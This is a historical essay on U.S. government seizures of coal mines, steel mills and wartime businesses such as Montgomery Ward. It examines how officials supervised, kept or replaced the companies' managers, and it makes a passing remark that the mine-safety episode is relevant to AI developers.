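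The judges added that Jones & Laughlin could withdraw from the government's program at any time and claim just compensation. An operating manager therefore kept his role partly because his company consented. If enough companies had withdrawn, Krug would have needed other people to run the mines. But Pewee's later experience suggests that withdrawal was a poor option for the owner too, because a court might decide that a mine closed by a strike had no rental value.

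Two weeks later, in *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp* (1946), the National Labor Relations Board ordered the company to bargain with the foremen as well. The company admitted that it was still the miners' employer under labor law, so for months it had been refusing to recognize a union that the government recognized in the same mines.

The company's main practical objection was safety. At one mine, accidents rose from 12 in the second half of 1943 to 27 in the first half of 1946, while the disciplinary slips foremen issued fell from 97 to 18. The company blamed the union, which had begun organizing the foremen in 1944. The Board's majority answered that the figures did not show the cause, and that at another mine the slips had fallen sharply without a rise in accidents. James Reynolds, who dissented, thought a foreman could not be loyal to both the company and his fellow union members. McAdoo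 had made much the same argument about railroad presidents and their boards.

Officials were reluctant to take on this dispute. Time reported that Moreell was trying to speed the return of the mines and had set up a test case on the foremen for the Supreme Court. The Labor Board noted that the Coal Mines Administrator wanted the courts to settle the question and was honoring the foremen's vote in the meantime.

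Southern mine owners refused to pay the five-cent royalty and sued to have the welfare fund declared illegal, but Brinley reports that they lost. By August 1 the Navy's paymaster had collected more than $3 million for the fund, which still had no trustees.

An administrative order in June had released certain mines from government possession, and people questioned whether it covered those of the Carter Coal Company in West Virginia. Truman removed the doubt on July 19 by ordering Krug to take possession of Carter's mines again. This second order, which the Truman Library publishes, gave the managers the same protection as before.

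### The safety code and the Centralia explosion

Krug could sign a union contract without the owners, but he needed the managers to control coal dust. On March 25, 1947, eight months after the federal safety code took effect, dust exploded in the Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine in Illinois and killed 111 men. According to an account in the Mine Safety Training Repository, the dusty conditions and the blasting methods violated both state law and the federal code under which the Coal Mines Administration was operating the mine.

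On April 4 Krug closed 518 mines that federal inspectors had declared unsafe, about a fifth of those he held. Lewis replied that the inspectors' own reports showed that only two of the 2,531 mines were safe. *Centralia Mine Disaster* gives a different version of his claim, that only two of the 3,345 mines inspected in 1946 fully complied with the code. Either version may overstate the danger, because Lewis was campaigning for stricter rules in the next contract and a mine could break some part of the code without being about to explode. But Krug's own closures show that his inspectors had found the hazards and that hundreds of dangerous mines had kept running under managers he could have overruled or replaced.

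The government's handling of mine safety is the part of the coal seizures most relevant to an AI developer. The government wrote new safety rules, kept the old managers and had inspectors check their work, but it did not act on the inspectors' findings until more than a hundred people had died. It had seized the mines to maintain production, and the managers' orders also put production first.

Lewis called a week of mourning from April 1 and then told the miners to return to any mine they considered safe. By April 13 output had recovered to 60 percent of normal. In August, after the seizure had ended, Congress asked the Bureau of Mines to inspect coal mines and report violations of the federal code to the states.

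### Full production, another strike and the return of the mines

The arrangement worked well for most of 1946, judged by coal output. By late summer the seized mines were producing 12 million tons a week, close to a record for the season and slightly below the 12.5 million that Clark gave as a normal week. This was mostly due to the contract, since the same managers had been there during the idle weeks of April and May.

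Peace lasted until October, when Lewis accused Krug of misreading the contract on vacation pay and the welfare fund and demanded new negotiations. The union then asked to cut the work week from 54 hours to 40 with no loss of pay. Clark put the cost of its demands at about $300 million a year. Krug told the union to apply to the wage board or bargain with the owners, and Lewis declared the contract over.

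The miners walked out on November 20, although a federal judge had ordered Lewis to withdraw his notice. The judge fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000 for contempt. Lewis sent the men back on December 7. In March 1947 the Supreme Court upheld Lewis's fine and cut the union's to $700,000, provided that the union obeyed the order, which it did. The operating managers had no part in any of this. The miners were striking against the government because it had become the party to their contract.

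The government also had trouble returning the mines. Krug offered in November to return them after 60 days even if the owners and the union had not agreed, but Lewis declined. The southern owners hoped the courts and Congress would weaken the union. When the president of their association, Edward Burke, proposed new talks during the strike, they forced him to resign. Lewis told a Senate committee that owners were content with the seizure because they had made record profits in 1946. Lewis had an interest in saying this, and Pewee made no such profits, but owners who kept their managers and sold their coal at a higher price were under less pressure to settle than owners of closed mines.

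Truman declared on December 31, 1946, that hostilities had ended, which meant the government's power to hold the mines would expire on June 30, 1947. Collisson told both sides that he would not ask Congress for more time, and the government gave up the mines on that date. Brinley found that the union again won major concessions on welfare and safety in the contract that the owners then had to negotiate for themselves.

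## Steel mills, 1952: executives who ran the plants while suing the government

On the night of April 8, 1952, Truman applied the coal-mine arrangement to most of the country's steel industry. The United Steelworkers of America planned to strike at 12:01 a.m., and American troops were fighting in Korea. Truman said in an address that he would break his oath if he failed to get those troops the weapons they needed (Truman Library, 1952). His Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, took possession of the mills at midnight and made the company presidents operating managers for the United States. They ran the mills for most of the next eight weeks while the largest companies fought the seizure in court.

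The dispute was about pay and union membership. In March the Wage Stabilization Board, a Korean War agency meant to restrain inflation, had recommended raising wages by 17½ cents an hour in three steps, adding six paid holidays, and requiring every worker to join the union (a union shop). The union accepted the next day. The companies refused to pay without higher steel prices, and Ellis Arnall, who ran price control, would not approve an increase on those grounds. In U.S. Steel's court filings, which appear in LoneDissent's *Chronology of Labor Dispute*, vice president John Stephens estimated that the recommendations would cost the company about $100 million in 1952 and $141 million a year after the last step. The steel executives expected Sawyer to impose these costs without the price increase that the coal owners had received in 1946.

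### What Sawyer told the presidents to do

Truman's Executive Order 10340 directed Sawyer to take whatever plants he thought necessary for national defense and to set the terms of employment in them. Unlike the War Labor Disputes Act, the order set no deadline for returning them. Sawyer was to return a plant when he judged that defense no longer required holding it and that it would keep running.

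Sawyer carried this out through his Order No. 1 and a telegram to each president, both printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952). He wrote that each man was "called upon as a loyal and patriotic citizen to serve" and asked for an acknowledgment by return wire. The president was to:

- keep the plants operating, subject to Sawyer's supervision and regulations;
- "proceed in accordance with previously prevailing practices" in making and distributing steel;
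- direct all officers and employees to carry on with their usual work;
- keep separate books for the period of government operation;
- fly the flag and post a notice of government possession;
- recommend the release of any property that the labor dispute did not affect, if he wished.

Order No. 1 declared that managers and employees were now serving the government. Sawyer left out coal and metal mines and most company railroads.

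Sawyer's list of seized companies has 71 names, which is the right count for the question of who managed the mills, because Sawyer appointed the heads of those companies to run them. He appointed only 68 men because three of them each headed two companies. Truman's list, in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10340* (1952), has 86 names because it often counts subsidiaries separately. It has six lines for Bethlehem Steel and its affiliates, while Sawyer's has one. Truman's list also omits a pipe maker, Taylor Forge, that is on Sawyer's.

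On April 11 Sawyer set up an organization in the Commerce Department to supervise them. A comptroller would design financial reports, a Production Division would review what the managers sent in, and a Compliance Division would audit and inspect. The department's solicitor would handle legal questions, and a liaison officer would help Sawyer deal with the plant managers. U.S. Steel's lawyer, Theodore Kiendl, described these divisions to the trial judge, according to LoneDissent's transcript. The organization gave Sawyer a way to check on the presidents, but he had no replacement team ready to run the furnaces if they stopped working.

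### Serving under protest

Benjamin Fairless, the president of U.S. Steel, accepted his appointment as operating manager in a telegram that also denied Sawyer had any right to make it. He wrote that he would serve "under protest", that neither he nor the company was acquiescing, and that they intended to go to court promptly.

On April 9, the first day of government operation, Youngstown Sheet & Tube, Republic and Bethlehem asked Alexander Holtzoff, a federal judge in Washington, for an emergency order against the seizure, and he refused. More companies sued over the following days. By the time of the oral argument in LoneDissent's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), there were seven cases. The companies sued Sawyer rather than Truman, which let the trial judge sidestep the government's argument that courts cannot control a president.

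The executives also argued their case in public. On the evening of April 9, Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, attacked the seizure on national radio and television on behalf of the whole industry. Sawyer had made him an operating manager the night before. Newspaper appeals supporting the industry urged readers to protest. McAdoo had barred the railroads from spending operating revenue on lobbying, but neither Sawyer's telegram nor Order No. 1 limited what the new managers could say or spend against the seizure.

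In court, the companies had to show that government control was doing them harm that money could not repair. Lewis Parsons, a vice president of U.S. Steel, swore that the company's managers needed complete freedom of judgment. He said they now had to assume that Sawyer, who had never managed a steel company, might revise any decision they made. Other executives feared that federal agents would see trade secrets and that competitors would then learn them. Parsons described orders that Sawyer might give but named none that had changed how U.S. Steel made or sold steel.

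The government's lawyers argued instead that management was "left in control" and that the companies could sue for any damages later. Both sides described the arrangement to suit their case, but the government's description of daily operations fits Sawyer's instructions better.

Parsons also warned that if costs rose and profits fell, U.S. Steel would reconsider its spending on new plants. The company was building a large one at Morrisville, Pennsylvania, which was about 35 percent complete at the start of the year. Sawyer could keep the existing mills open, but his orders left the decision to invest in new ones with the company, which gave it leverage even after the seizure.

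One operating manager, Edwin Lavino, tried to resign. He ran a Philadelphia company that made furnace linings and ferromanganese, an ingredient of steel, but not steel itself. His workers belonged to the steelworkers' union, though the company had taken no part in the national wage talks. His copy of Sawyer's telegram was addressed to the president of an unnamed steel company. Lavino acknowledged the appointment, flew the flag and reserved his legal rights. On April 12 Sawyer limited the seizure to Lavino's three unionized plants. Two days later Lavino asked Sawyer to return those too and end his appointment. He had received no answer by April 18, when his company sued to end both the seizure and the appointment.

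### The wage increase that Sawyer prepared

Sawyer put off using the power the companies feared most. On April 12 he said he would not change pay while John Steelman, the acting director of defense mobilization, was holding talks between the two sides. Steelman ended those talks on April 15, and Sawyer said he would proceed "promptly but not precipitately".

On April 18 Sawyer, who by his own account wanted to get the government out of the steel business, met each side separately and proposed one last joint meeting. The companies first wanted to know what price increase a settlement would bring, and nobody could tell them that day. Sawyer postponed the meeting and said he would begin considering wages early the next week, after consulting Truman and the attorney general. Two days later he told the television program Meet the Press, "There will certainly be some wage increases granted." Time's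 *Deadlock in Steel* describes him as reluctant and hoping to return the mills soon, with the government's wage and price officials really setting the policy. Sawyer could raise wages, but Arnall controlled the prices that would have paid for the increase.

Stephens, who had negotiated with the union since 1942, gave the fullest account of why U.S. Steel objected. The two sides disagreed on more than 100 points, and press reports suggested that Sawyer would settle only the six that concerned wages and benefits. The company would then have nothing to trade for what it wanted, such as more control over how it assigned workers. It also could not easily take back a raise, because it had made no general wage cut in 15 years. R. E. McMath of Bethlehem pointed to the coal seizure of 1946, which he had seen as a vice president of a mining company. The owners had to accept Krug's contract to get their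 mines back.

U.S. Steel had originally asked for a full injunction against the seizure, but at the hearing in late April it asked the trial judge, David Pine, only to stop Sawyer from changing the terms of employment. The rest of the seizure could stay in place for the time being. Evidently the largest steel company would accept flags, separate books and a supervisor in Washington, but not a wage increase it had not agreed to.

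The government urged Judge Pine to stay out of the wage question. Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge argued that the industry was already willing to give a package worth 20 cents an hour, and that if Sawyer granted that much and Pine blocked it, the two sides would lose the progress they had made (LoneDissent, 1952).

Pine ruled on April 29 that the seizure was illegal. He refused U.S. Steel's narrower request because granting it would imply that the seizure might be lawful, and the company went back to its original request the same day. The government warned that the union would strike at once if the companies got their mills back, but Pine had already said that even a strike "with all its awful results" would do less harm than accepting unlimited presidential power.

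On April 30 he ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. The appeals court suspended that order within hours. On May 1 it refused the companies' request for a condition to protect them during the suspension, so for two days Sawyer was free to raise wages.

On May 3 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. It left Sawyer in possession of the mills but barred him from changing any term of employment unless the companies and the union agreed. This was roughly what U.S. Steel had asked Pine for at the hearing. Sawyer never put the wage increase into effect, and the companies still called it "threatened" in their brief to the justices (LoneDissent's copy).

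### The ruling of June 2, 1952

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government. Justice Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from a law or from the Constitution, and that it came from neither. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed him to take property. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes. Black held that a president's military command did not extend to taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production, and that only Congress could make such a policy. Because the seizure was unlawful, the Court did not have to decide whether Sawyer could turn company presidents into federal managers or how closely he had to supervise them. The companies took back their mills, and the steelworkers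 struck for 53 days.

A lawyer today would also ask whether an operating manager exercises enough federal power to count as an officer of the United States. The Constitution requires the president to appoint such officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress can by law let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint lower-ranking officers.

The steel presidents' obedience is weak evidence that executives who stay in place will carry out a policy they oppose. Sawyer told them to keep making steel as before, which they wanted to do anyway, since a strike would have closed their mills. They also had good reason to be patient, because their lawyers were in court from the first day and a judge ruled in their favor within three weeks. The wage increase would have tested whether they would carry out a policy they opposed, but the Supreme Court's order of May 3 prevented it.

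Stephens assumed that if Sawyer ordered the increase, U.S. Steel would start paying it by the next pay period. That suggests the company would have complied and kept suing. But Stephens was trying to convince a judge that the harm was urgent. A wage increase is also unusually easy to enforce, because an auditor can check the payroll. If Sawyer had ordered the companies to favor certain customers or develop a new alloy, he would have depended on the presidents' judgment and effort, and his Compliance Division would have found it much harder to tell real difficulty from deliberate delay.

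## Factories and Montgomery Ward, 1941–1945: what was done when owners refused to cooperate

During the Second World War, the War Department had to run several businesses whose owners refused to cooperate, whereas Sawyer always had the help of the steel mills' presidents. Owners who refused were rare. Judge Evans (1945), in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, noted that the National War Labor Board and its branches handled about 362,000 disputes and wage cases between January 1942 and October 1944, and that the Board sent only 31 to President Roosevelt. Some of those 31 involved defiant unions rather than companies.

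The War Department dealt with hostile managers differently in three cases. At Air Associates it pressed the directors to replace the president, and at S. A. Woods it hired another company to run the plant. At Montgomery Ward its officers ran the business themselves, after the Commerce Department had tried and failed. Much of the surviving detail comes from the War Department's side. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* relies mainly on a manuscript by John Ohly, the labor official who wrote the memo on the Salem tanneries. The Army later published an edited version of that manuscript as *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (Ohly, 1999).

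### Air Associates: a new president for a few months

Air Associates began as a small dealer in standard airplane parts and moved into manufacturing as the aircraft program grew. By the fall of 1941 it had about $1.4 million in Army contracts and substantial Navy ones, but strikes were delaying deliveries. The United Automobile Workers had narrowly won an election there in June. Management kept challenging the result and would not work with the National Defense Mediation Board, the predecessor of the National War Labor Board.

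The Army Air Forces first threatened to cancel its contracts with the company. Management did not give in, and the Air Forces found that it could not place the orders elsewhere soon enough. After disorder and some destruction of property at the plant in Bendix, New Jersey, Roosevelt ordered the seizure on October 30. Colonel Roy Jones, who headed the Air Forces' procurement office for the eastern United States, took possession the next morning.

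Production soon returned to normal, but the dispute remained. The War Department could not appoint the company's officers, but it could decide when to return the plant. It also had some financial leverage, because Air Associates needed advance payments on its Army and Navy contracts and was so short of money that officials doubted it could afford the wages the union wanted. The directors reluctantly dismissed the president, F. Leroy Hill, and the vice president, Harold Crow. According to Time, the Army had made their dismissal a condition for returning the plant, and it was the first time in the defense program that the government had forced out a company's management over a labor dispute.

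The new president agreed to meet the union, which was the Army's main requirement, but was no more willing than Hill to accept the union's demands. The Army stayed out of the talks because it wanted both sides to see it as neutral and believed that the people who would have to live with a contract should negotiate it. On December 19, with the country now at war, an assistant to Secretary of War Henry Stimson recommended leaving by the end of the month even without an agreement. The Air Forces had decided it could get the parts elsewhere after all. The company and the union signed a contract on December 26, and the Army left three days later.

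Changing the president had helped produce a union contract in about two months, but the new management did not last much longer than the seizure. Within three months of the Army's departure, the company was behind on production again. According to *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, production improved only when the old management regained control in April 1942. The company's weak finances may have been partly to blame. Still, the War Department had wanted a president who would talk to the union, and a president willing to do that could not necessarily deliver aircraft parts on time.

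### S. A. Woods: another company under contract

The War Department could not use the same method at S. A. Woods, because the president, Harry Dodge, and his vice president controlled the shares. The company made artillery shells, woodworking machinery and electric motors in South Boston. On August 1, 1942, the National War Labor Board ordered the company to accept three union demands: maintenance of membership, arbitration of disputes under the contract, and a procedure for changing production rates. Dodge refused and invited the Board to sue him so that the courts could decide whether it had the power to give such orders, but the Board declined.

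The union did not strike, because the Board had promised that the government would enforce the order. The shell plant was therefore in full production when the Army arrived. *Executive Order 9225* (Roosevelt, 1942) let the Secretary of War operate the plant through any person or organization the Secretary chose, and set no deadline for returning it.

Major Ralph Gow took possession on the evening of August 19 with about 200 military police. He had been a production manager at a private company, according to the podcast HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston*, which quotes Ohly's book at length. At first Gow took only the shell plant and the company's records. Dodge offered to cooperate fully if the government stopped there and promised to fight if it did not. The next morning the War Department took the other two plants. On August 21, Gow made Dodge and the general manager leave.

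Gow then had to do much of the work that the company presidents did in the coal and steel seizures. He had to decide who could see the records, who would sort the mail, and what would happen to the national sales force and the branch offices. The company ended its employees' group insurance, so Gow negotiated with insurers to keep the workers covered. He had invoices and bills changed to show his name. Officials got the impression from the company's representatives that it was preparing for a long fight and a suit for damages. War Department officials also doubted that the Army could lawfully apply the union-membership rule to workers on a federal payroll.

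In late September the War Department decided to turn the plant over to another private company. It chose the Murray Company of Texas, a small manufacturer of cotton-processing machinery, after its own labor staff and the national union had vouched for Murray's labor policies. HUB History gives the terms of the contract that the department proposed in October:

- The government would condemn the South Boston properties, meaning that it would use a legal proceeding to take the right to use them, in return for compensation.
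- Murray would rent the buildings and machinery at a percentage of their appraised value.
- Murray would take over most of the inventory at cost, but would pay for woodworking machinery and repair parts only if it used them.
- The government would give Murray shell contracts similar to those that Woods had held.

Murray also signed a contract with the union that included everything the Board had ordered. Gow announced that the troops would leave by October 14, eight weeks after they arrived.

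Murray kept making shells and honored the union contract, but the government found it hard to dismiss. The Army's Ordnance Department could buy all its shells elsewhere for less, and it repeatedly proposed ending the contracts. But by then the country was short of woodworking machinery, and many lumber mills used Woods machines and could get spare parts only from the South Boston plant. Murray had no obligation to make machines or parts without the more profitable shell orders, and returning the plant to Dodge would probably have caused a strike. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson backed the officials who wanted to stay, so the Ordnance Department had to keep paying extra for shells to keep open a woodworking business that had never been part of the dispute.

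The Ordnance Department stopped ordering shells after Germany's surrender. The government's right to use the property expired on June 30, 1945, and Murray got two months to move out. The War Department was prepared to leave even if labor trouble followed, and it returned the plant to its owners at the end of August. Dodge sued, and a federal court eventually awarded the company $889,743.73. Dodge was still running the company when he died in 1957.

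The War Department's labor officials thought the case proved that a private company could run a seized plant for the government against the owner's wishes, but the Army never did it again. Under Murray, the union had the terms the Board had ordered for almost three years, far longer than Air Associates' replacement president lasted. However, the government had no say in how Dodge would treat the union once he was back.

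### Montgomery Ward, April 1944: the chairman carried out

Montgomery Ward was a much larger business and an unlikely one for the government to run. It sold about $600 million of goods a year through catalogs and 640 stores, and had about 70,000 employees. Its catalog listed 130,000 items, and its own factories made less than 2 percent of what it sold. The chairman, Sewell Avery, detested organized labor and the New Deal. In 1942 he accepted a union contract in Chicago only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to.

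When that contract expired in December 1943, Avery refused to renew it, arguing that the union no longer represented a majority of the workers. The Board ordered him to extend it until the workers could vote. He refused again, and the union called a strike on April 12, 1944. About 5,500 people stopped work, and some members of other unions refused to make deliveries to the company.

The War Department argued that a civilian agency should handle the seizure, and this time it prevailed. *Executive Order 9438* (Roosevelt, 1944) directed the Secretary of Commerce, Jesse Jones, to take the company's Chicago properties and run them on the Board's terms. Unlike the coal orders, it had no clause letting managers keep their functions. According to Waxman and Weitzman, Jones's under secretary, Wayne Taylor, went to see Avery on April 26 and was later joined by a federal marshal, eight deputies and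 almost four dozen soldiers, but Avery would not give way. The next morning Avery sat down in his office, where Taylor was meeting Attorney General Francis Biddle, and refused to move. Biddle ordered the soldiers to carry him out. Front pages across the country ran a photograph of soldiers carrying the chairman, his arms crossed.

Avery kept his authority over the company, which had hundreds of stores that the government had not seized. He managed most of its affairs by telephone. The American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018) describes the Commerce Department as only "nominally" running the business. Federal agents patrolled the Chicago plant, where posters forbade firing anyone without the government's approval. According to *Time*, when a junior executive tore one down, the agents handcuffed him and took him to jail. The agents could protect workers from dismissal, but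 this did not amount to managing a mail-order house.

The seizure was also unpopular. In a Gallup poll released on May 6, about 60 percent of Americans called it a mistake. The House and Senate both investigated it, and Roosevelt was facing an election that year. The Chicago workers voted to keep their union, and Jones returned the properties on May 9.

In two weeks the government had ended a strike and settled who represented the workers, but it had not obtained a contract. Avery refused to extend the old contract even after the union won the vote, and talks on a new one broke down, partly over maintenance of membership. On May 21 the government seized a Ward factory in Springfield, Illinois, that made parts for military aircraft, and the War Department was still operating it the following January. The main dispute between Avery and the Board continued through the rest of the year.

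### General Byron runs the stores

In December 1944 workers struck at four Ward stores in and around Detroit. Vandals invaded Ward stores in Detroit three times in three weeks, overturning counters and trampling merchandise. In a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Roosevelt warned that workers in critical war plants might join the strike. The War Department again objected to running the company, but officials now cited the Commerce Department's failure as a reason to send the Army. On December 28 the Army took over Ward properties in nine cities, including the Chicago headquarters but only ten of the company's 640 stores.

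Major General Joseph Byron left Avery at his desk and took the office next door. Time's *The Army's Here Again* describes the first days. Byron's staff used a pay telephone down the hall until the Signal Corps installed an Army switchboard, and they turned the company auditorium into an office. Company officials refused to hand over the books, so Byron's officers found the records themselves. Avery told reporters he was still running the company, but by the end of the week he had no work to do and spent his days with the company's lawyers.

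Byron's method worked better than carrying Avery out, because Byron had the records and could dismiss anyone at the seized properties who refused to follow orders. According to *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, the Army discharged store managers and top supervisors. The Army also took over several establishments that were not involved in the dispute, because the seized ones could not operate without them.

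By the end of the seizure, the Army was using 75 officers, 50 enlisted men and women, and 15 civilians. With a staff that small, it depended on company supervisors who had stayed, and it had to check constantly that they were following its rules.

The National War Labor Board had written its orders in general terms, expecting managers and unions to work out the details. When a company refused to take part, the Army had to work them out itself. Byron's staff consulted Washington even on small questions. Ward's had banned union bulletin boards, and the Army got a ruling from the National Labor Relations Board before changing the policy. When the unions asked to see individual wage rates, the Army consulted three agencies. The National Labor Relations Board answered that labor law did not require the Army to release the figures. The Justice Department thought releasing them would not change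 the terms of employment, and the National War Labor Board called it good practice. The Army then gave the unions the figures.

One union later asked for changes to all the basic terms of employment at some of the properties, but the seizure ended before anyone had to decide on them.

### How lawsuits and money slowed the Army

The government went to court on the day of the seizure, asking for a ruling that it held the properties lawfully and an order barring the company and sixteen of its officers from interfering. On January 27, 1945, the trial judge ruled against the government in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (Sullivan, 1945). The War Labor Disputes Act covered plants equipped for manufacturing, mining or production, and he held that selling goods was not production. He also found that the Constitution alone did not give the president power to seize stores far from any fighting.

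Sullivan suspended his judgment while the government appealed, so Byron could stay. In March the Supreme Court declined to take the case before the appeals court had ruled. The Army ran the stores for more than four months despite the ruling that it had no right to. Because the War Department feared damaging its appeal, it did very little to impose maintenance of membership or the union's other main demands. Avery had lost control of the properties, but his lawyers had kept the government from doing most of what it had seized the properties to do.

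In June a divided appeals court reversed Sullivan. The majority read "production" to include handling and transporting goods. The ruling removed the legal obstacle, but disputes over the company's revenues made progress almost as difficult as before.

The Board had ordered Ward's to pay workers the raises they should already have received. The Trotskyist writer Preis (1945) put this back pay at $1,342,000, while Time's *Experiment Querulous* later gave $800,000. The Army hoped to pay it from the seized properties' earnings, but they never earned enough. Preis, who wanted to show that Ward's could afford the back pay, reported that the whole company's net profit for the first quarter of 1945 was nearly $4.8 million, 44 percent higher than a year earlier. Most of its stores were outside the seizure, so the increase is little evidence of how well the Army ran the stores it held, but it does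 suggest that losing ten stores put hardly any financial pressure on Avery.

### What survived at Ward's

The War Department wanted to return Ward's properties as soon as Japan surrendered, but objections from the Labor Department and the attorney general delayed the return by two months. The government gave the properties back at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the day before it filed its response to Ward's Supreme Court appeal. In *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot. This erased the favorable ruling the government had won in June and left unresolved whether a president could seize a retailer.

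By October the Army had put most of the union's demands into effect. Avery promptly canceled maintenance of membership and the deduction of union dues from pay. A War Department official told Time, "We haven't accomplished a damned thing." This was a little too harsh, because Avery let workers keep the raises the Army had given them. Back pay was still unresolved.

The Army had paid out $1.2 million more than it collected. Ward's paid the Army $719,320 and withheld the other $480,680 as damages for lost goodwill, extra record-keeping and the wage increases. The Army had also spent about $450,000 on the occupation, mainly on pay and living costs for its staff, and Ward's did not intend to cover that either. If the company never paid more, the government lost about $931,000.

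The stores were still in good condition when the Army left. Ward's was pleased with the stock the Army had built up for Christmas, and one company official doubted that the seizure had changed how much customers bought. Byron's officers had kept the department stores running for nearly ten months against the chairman's wishes. But they never controlled the company's shares or board, and Avery was still chairman when they left.

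## Choosing a military or a civilian operator

The president had a good deal of freedom in choosing which department would carry out a seizure, and named it in the seizure order. Roosevelt and Truman used at least five departments, usually choosing one that already bought from the business or dealt with its industry.

| Seizing agency | Examples of what it held | Earlier connection to the business |
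|---|---|---|
| War Department (Department of the Army from 1947) | Air Associates, S. A. Woods, Montgomery Ward from December 1944, most of the national railroad seizures | Army contracts and military transport; almost none with Ward's stores |
| Navy Department | Machine shops around San Francisco | Navy contracts |
| Interior Department | Coal mines | Regulation of mining and fuel |
| Commerce Department | Montgomery Ward in April 1944, steel mills in 1952 | General dealings with business |
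| Office of Defense Transportation | Railroads in 1946 | Coordination of wartime transport |

The number of orders each agency received is a poor measure of how much it ran. *Executive Order 9466* (Roosevelt, 1944) gave the Navy 99 businesses at once, including an envelope company and three makers of laundry machinery. Each of the Interior Department's main coal orders covered thousands of mines.

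Civilian managers could still run a company that a military agency had seized. The machine shop order told the Navy to leave managers in charge as far as possible, as the coal orders had told the Interior Department. Ten days later, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9473* (1944) gave the War Department the same instruction for a nickel plant in West Virginia.

The Army Appropriations Act of 1916 let the president take railroads "through the Secretary of War", which favored the Army as operator. Truman's 1946 order, in the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, instead gave the lines to the civilian Office of Defense Transportation. To do this, it also cited the First War Powers Act, which let him move functions between agencies. In 1948 and 1950 he used the Army again.

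### Why the War Department objected

The War Department rarely wanted to run seized companies. In the 1920s its planners for industrial mobilization consistently avoided planning to control the railroads, according to *The Army and Industrial Manpower*. During World War II the department opposed seizures in which the Army had no direct interest, and it tried hard to avoid taking Montgomery Ward, the Salem tanneries, and a group of textile mills in Fall River, Massachusetts. Some Fall River mills made insect netting for the military, but the ones the department had to take over made luxury goods for civilians.

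The department set out its case most fully in December 1944, when Roosevelt was about to seize Ward's for the second time. It argued that by running a mail-order business, the military would intrude improperly into civilian and economic life. It also expected that it would lose prestige when it most needed the public's confidence, and that diverting troops while combat needs were serious would hurt morale. The Germans had opened their Ardennes offensive that month.

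The argument about troops is weaker than it sounds. The Army had 125 officers and enlisted people on the Ward seizure when it ended, and it later supervised nearly all the country's major railroads with fewer than 50. The objection to military intrusion is more serious, because enforcing labor policy in the Salem tanneries would have been hard to describe as a military task.

### Why presidents chose it anyway

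The War Department had officers all over the country who already dealt with manufacturers, such as the procurement officer who took over Air Associates. It also employed civilians directly in government-owned plants, so it had some experience as an industrial employer. It could order an officer to a factory overnight, while a civilian department might first have to find someone willing to go.

The foreword to *The Army and Industrial Manpower* calls the War Department and the Army "incomparably more efficient for getting things done" than anything else the president had. The Army's chief of military history wrote the foreword, so this is hardly a neutral opinion. But officials outside the War Department made a similar judgment when they gave it Montgomery Ward after the Commerce Department had failed there.

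Practice also helped. The department's labor staff drew up a list of duties for the officer handling labor relations at a seized plant. Before the Army left, he was supposed to clear up pending grievances, hand over any union dues and press for a contract. Under the list, the Army was to leave at the end of a shift if the government had been funding operations, and during a shift if the company had.

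Most of these seizures were less dramatic than the one at Ward's. In August 1944, about 5,000 workers struck at Cleveland Graphite Bronze, a bearing maker, after it fired a man for allegedly breaking a 75-cent lock to get into his locker. The company reopened on September 6 under Lieutenant Colonel George D. Lynn, and the Army left about two months later, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*. The U.S. Conciliation Service eventually decided the dispute over the firing in the company's favor.

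When a company cooperated, the officers' main difficulty was often stopping its managers from abusing the arrangement. Some supervisors were eager to punish strikers while the Army held the plant, so in some plants the Army required managers to get its approval for any serious disciplinary action, usually only until tempers cooled. Unions also tried to use the Army, for example to remove unfriendly supervisors or to win concessions they had failed to get from the company.

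### Soldiers outside, managers inside

In some seizures, the Army mainly supplied force. In June 1941 strikers shut the North American Aviation plant in Inglewood, California, which made military aircraft. Roosevelt ordered the War Department to take it over, and about 2,500 soldiers cleared away the pickets. The company's managers kept running the plant, with an Army officer in charge. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* describes production as the only objective. The War Department had no dispute with the managers and so no reason to replace them. The workers returned, and the Army left in early July.

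The Philadelphia transit strike of August 1944 was more difficult because the strikers were resisting a change in the company's employment policy. White employees of the Philadelphia Transportation Company stopped work when eight Black employees were about to train as trolley operators. War workers could not get to their jobs. Roosevelt ordered the company seized on August 3, and the War Department sent Major General Philip Hayes, who already commanded the Army's regional service organization. Hayes brought in about 5,000 troops and warned strikers that they could lose their jobs and draft deferments. Service was back to normal within a week of the strike's start, and the eight men resumed their training.

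Here the government made a change that many employees opposed, and military force clearly helped. But the strikers were trying to stop the streetcars, and a stoppage is easy to see and fairly easy to punish. Hayes did not have to judge whether managers were doing skilled work badly on purpose, and he could leave the schedules and repairs to the people who normally handled them.

### Railroad presidents in uniform

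The Army took over the railroads on December 27, 1943, three days before a planned national strike. TIME's *Labor* (1944) describes two officers arriving at the Union Pacific's headquarters in Omaha with mimeographed copies of the order. The railroad's president, Bill Jeffers, told them to ask for anything they wanted. The company found them desks, and Jeffers's assistant gave them an advertising folder with a map of the network to study.

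The Army made Frederick Williamson, the president of the New York Central, a colonel in charge of the eastern region. Six other railroad heads became colonels and, according to TIME, "continued at their desks". Fares still went to the companies. The Army sent one lieutenant to a four-mile railroad in Pennsylvania that had two employees, and decided after four days that the railroad didn't need him. The seizure ended on January 18, 1944, according to *National archives* (2016), a guide to Army records.

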